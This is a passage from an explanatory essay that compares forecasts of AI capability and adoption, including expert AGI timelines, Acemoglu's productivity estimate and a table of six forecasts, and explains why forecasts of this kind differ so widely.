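A researcher at Epoch AI made a more personal forecast in an essay on how close AI is to taking his job. He counted a task, such as rebuilding the interactive website for GATE, as completed only if he would want to use the result. He pointed out that his forecast for these tasks doesn't mean he expects to lose his job by early 2029. AI can do a job's tasks well enough in a trial without the employer having reorganised the job around it.

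AI Futures, a forecasting group, also focuses on capability. It forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding and relies heavily on METR's time horizons. In April 2026, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This demanding definition concerns what AI can do, so AGI could exist while most firms used it very little. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

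Economists who forecast growth usually have to estimate adoption. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The 23% came from the same study of computer vision that Brookings described. Using average cost savings of about 14% on the automated tasks, he calculated that total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade.

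| Forecast | Mainly about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: AI able to largely automate AI research | Capability | 25% chance by early 2029, 50% by early 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Capability | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Davidson: AI goes from doing 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% | Adoption | About 10 years |
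| GATE: economic growth during automation | Capability, with almost no adoption lag | About 6% to 60% a year |
| Acemoglu: productivity gain from AI | Adoption, with little improvement in AI | At most 0.66% over 10 years |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues: productivity gain from AI | Adoption | 1.4% over 3 years |

Much of the difference between GATE's forecast and Acemoglu's comes from what each leaves out. In GATE, AI can eventually do every task, and there is no integration lag. Acemoglu accounts for firms that find AI unprofitable, but he relies on early estimates of which tasks AI could affect and how much it would save. If AI improves quickly and firms adopt it slowly, growth could fall between the two forecasts for many years.

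Capability forecasts also disagree by much more than the two years in the S-curve example. Greenblatt's 50% date for automating AI research is 17 years earlier than the experts' median date for AGI. These forecasts are for different milestones, but the gap is large enough that uncertainty about capability may matter as much as uncertainty about adoption.

How much deployment lag to add depends on the capability being forecast. When AI can first do a task, it still has to become reliable and spread, which could take decades. But by the time AI outperforms nearly all professionals in every office occupation, firms may have spent years adopting weaker systems. If AGI arrives in 2050, adding 20 years for deployment would probably be a mistake, because even on the 20-year path in the example, AI would already be doing 90% of those office tasks.
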